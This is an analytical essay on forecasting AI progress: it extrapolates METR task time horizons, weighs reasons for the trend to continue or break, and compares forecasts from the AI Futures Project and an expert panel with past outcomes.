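Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. The table shows three ways to project the horizon forward from there, and also extends each curve into the past.

| | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Each doubling takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months ago | 4.0 hours | 6.0 hours | 2.1 hours |
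| 6 months ago | 13 hours | 15 hours | 11 hours |
| Now | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| In 12 months | 400 hours | 580 hours | 320 hours |
| In 24 months | 4,100 hours | 55,000 hours | 1,600 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the three values in the last row are about two years, 28 years, and ten months of work. A year ago, the highest and lowest curves differed by less than a factor of three, while METR's range for Opus 4.6 alone spanned a factor of twelve. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029, much as the population did in the 1960 formula.

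A sudden change would be even harder to anticipate. If the doubling time returned to seven months tomorrow, the horizon in two years would be about 430 hours, but the curve would match the one with a constant doubling time at every date up to today.

The longer record does favour shorter doubling times, since they have fallen from 210 days to about 110. But a single change in how developers train models could produce the same record without leading to further acceleration. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a logistic curve because growth has not slowed, and because tiny differences in the early data would give very different ceilings. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, METR's formula for a horizon does not use release dates, so the exponential growth is purely an observation.

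### Reasons for the trend to continue

One reason is that companies keep using more computing power to train models, because chips improve and investors provide more money. Scaling laws describe what they get in return. These are regularities, found by experiment, in how a language model's error at predicting text falls as its developers increase computing power, data and the number of adjustable values. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that

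error ≈ a × C^(−0.05),

where C is computing power and a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computing power then reduces the error by 11 percent. The pattern held over a more than millionfold range, which makes it one of the better reasons for stability in this field. However, it concerns errors in predicting text, and no established law converts those into the length of task a model can complete.

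*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a model from Epoch AI, a research group, which uses scaling laws to estimate the computing power needed for AI that would transform the world. With the default inputs, the median date for such AI was 2036. Epoch did not adopt this as its overall forecast, because the inputs were extrapolations of historical trends.

AI may also speed up its own development. If better models help researchers build the next ones sooner, the doubling time should shrink. This would justify the middle column of the table, as long as nothing else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, slows the researchers down.

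### Reasons for it to break

Spending cannot keep multiplying for long. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it reaches $81 billion after four years and $2.2 trillion after seven. Power stations take years to build, and developers already use much of the good text on the public web. These limits imply that growth will slow, but not when, like the theories of falling birth rates that Keyfitz examined.

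*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January figures, makes a more precise argument about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. When reinforcement learning used only 1 percent of a developer's computing power, the developer could increase that amount tenfold by buying 9 percent more computing power in total. Once it uses half, a tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much total computing power. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, from a pace of tenfold growth in time horizons a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so METR's figures do not yet show the slowdown.

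Critics also doubt that the test tasks represent real work. METR chose tasks that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people nevertheless share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

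Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible as described, an objection Naam discusses. OpenAI's figures also show rapid progress. Its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March.

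If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would equal about five doublings, so at the current pace performance on real work would trail performance on the tests by 18 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, which would mean that performance on useful work is improving more slowly than performance on the tests.

Many jobs need more than 50 percent reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that success may fall exponentially with task length, because the model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would then succeed 80 percent of the time on 13-hour tasks, and 99 percent of the time only on 35-minute tasks. GPT-5's success rate fell somewhat faster at first, reaching 80 percent at 25 minutes rather than the 44 this rule predicts. METR expects horizons at higher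 reliability to grow at a similar rate, in which case requiring higher reliability would also delay the date when models can do tasks of a given length by a fixed amount.

### The AI Futures Project and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. One curve behind it assumed that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. That June, a blogger called titotal argued that this assumption almost determined the forecast, and that neither past data nor a worked-out theory supported the curve.

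If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months whether it starts at 40 hours or at one minute. The forecast was supposed to be based on the measured starting horizon, but that measurement hardly affects the forecast date.

The forecasters corrected some errors but defended the general shape of the curve. Someone who can complete a one-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, so later doublings could be easier than earlier ones. An AI that could do tasks of any length would also have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't imply that each doubling should take a tenth less time than the last, or say when the acceleration should start. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed the disagreement over this curve among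 the "huge weaknesses" of their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because it could lead to vastly different predictions. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

Their forecasts have moved in both directions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

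Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, from less than three months earlier, had given such a speed-up a probability below 4 percent. They then extended several series:

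| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but much of the evidence comes from the past year at one company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic also made METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. The last row has a further weakness. If the model gave the present such a low probability, the runs that match it are unusual, and there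 is little reason to trust their later predictions. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model had been wrong.

The forecast may also change the outcome it predicts. It comes with a call for an urgent pause or slowdown in AI development, and if governments or companies agree, the forecast date could pass without showing whether the calculation was right.

### A panel with a median of 2050

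The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel in April and May 2026 about a broader milestone. The AI had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

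Without the assumption, the experts' date is later. If the total probability by 2100 is 80 percent, it reaches 50 percent around 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent. The wording of survey questions also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, because the question had asked people to predict the panel's later judgement, but the report presented their answers as their own probabilities of the outcome.

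The panel answered before METR's findings about Anthropic, and the panel's short-term forecasts already looked cautious. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This is evidence that the panel underestimated progress on test tasks, but it is weaker evidence about when AI could do every office job.

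### How earlier forecasts turned out

Many forecasts have been too low. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025. In the same month, Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best score was about 5 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version. Percentage scores have to level off near 100 whatever happens to ability, so further scores on this test will not show whether progress has slowed.

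Simple extrapolation of the horizon was also too cautious. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that leading models of 2025 were one to three months ahead of the seven-month line. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 15 to 40 hours as the middle of her range. By March she considered this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The horizon of a working week reported in November is at the top of the 15 to 40 hours she gave in January.

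Another trend forecast failed within months. It used data up to April 2026 to project models' time horizon on questions they must answer without first writing out their reasoning. The median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

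However, the boldest forecasts were too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was just over 2 hours. *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve showed 4 hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was still 1.5 hours the following April. One reader of tdo's post had correctly doubted that any model would come close in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised this estimate to 75 percent.

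A projection can also be impossible to grade, because the later measurement may give only a lower bound. In April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used scores on other tests to project a 16-hour time horizon for Claude Mythos. METR then measured a horizon of "at least 16" hours, so the projection could have been exactly right or far too low.

### What the next two years could show

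Extending the chart itself will become difficult. If the horizon reaches 4,000 hours, timing four people on one task of that length would take eight years of paid work. Other observations will have to help distinguish the views:

| Observation by late 2028 | Evidence for continued growth | Evidence for a break |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with measured human times | Models complete projects lasting months | The doubling time stays above seven months for a year |
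| Work inside AI companies | The length at 80% success rises from minutes to a day or more | It rises slowly while test scores keep improving |
| Tasks that need judgement | METR's staff use tests that AI designed | They still reject nearly all of them |
| Spending on computing power | Spending levels off and horizons keep doubling | Both level off together |

Naam's figures imply an internal length of about 12 minutes for OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Two years later, it would be 20 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, or 48 minutes if it doubled every year, so even a rough measurement could distinguish the two rates.

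The forecast for 2027 can be proved wrong sooner. If companies still depend on human researchers at the end of that year, and there has been no deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the date they now consider likely. That would support the panel's date less than an early arrival would count against it. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two views, one with a 50 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at almost everything before 2028 and the other with a 2 percent chance. Their credence in the first view would rise to 96 percent if this happened, but fall only to 34 percent if it didn't.
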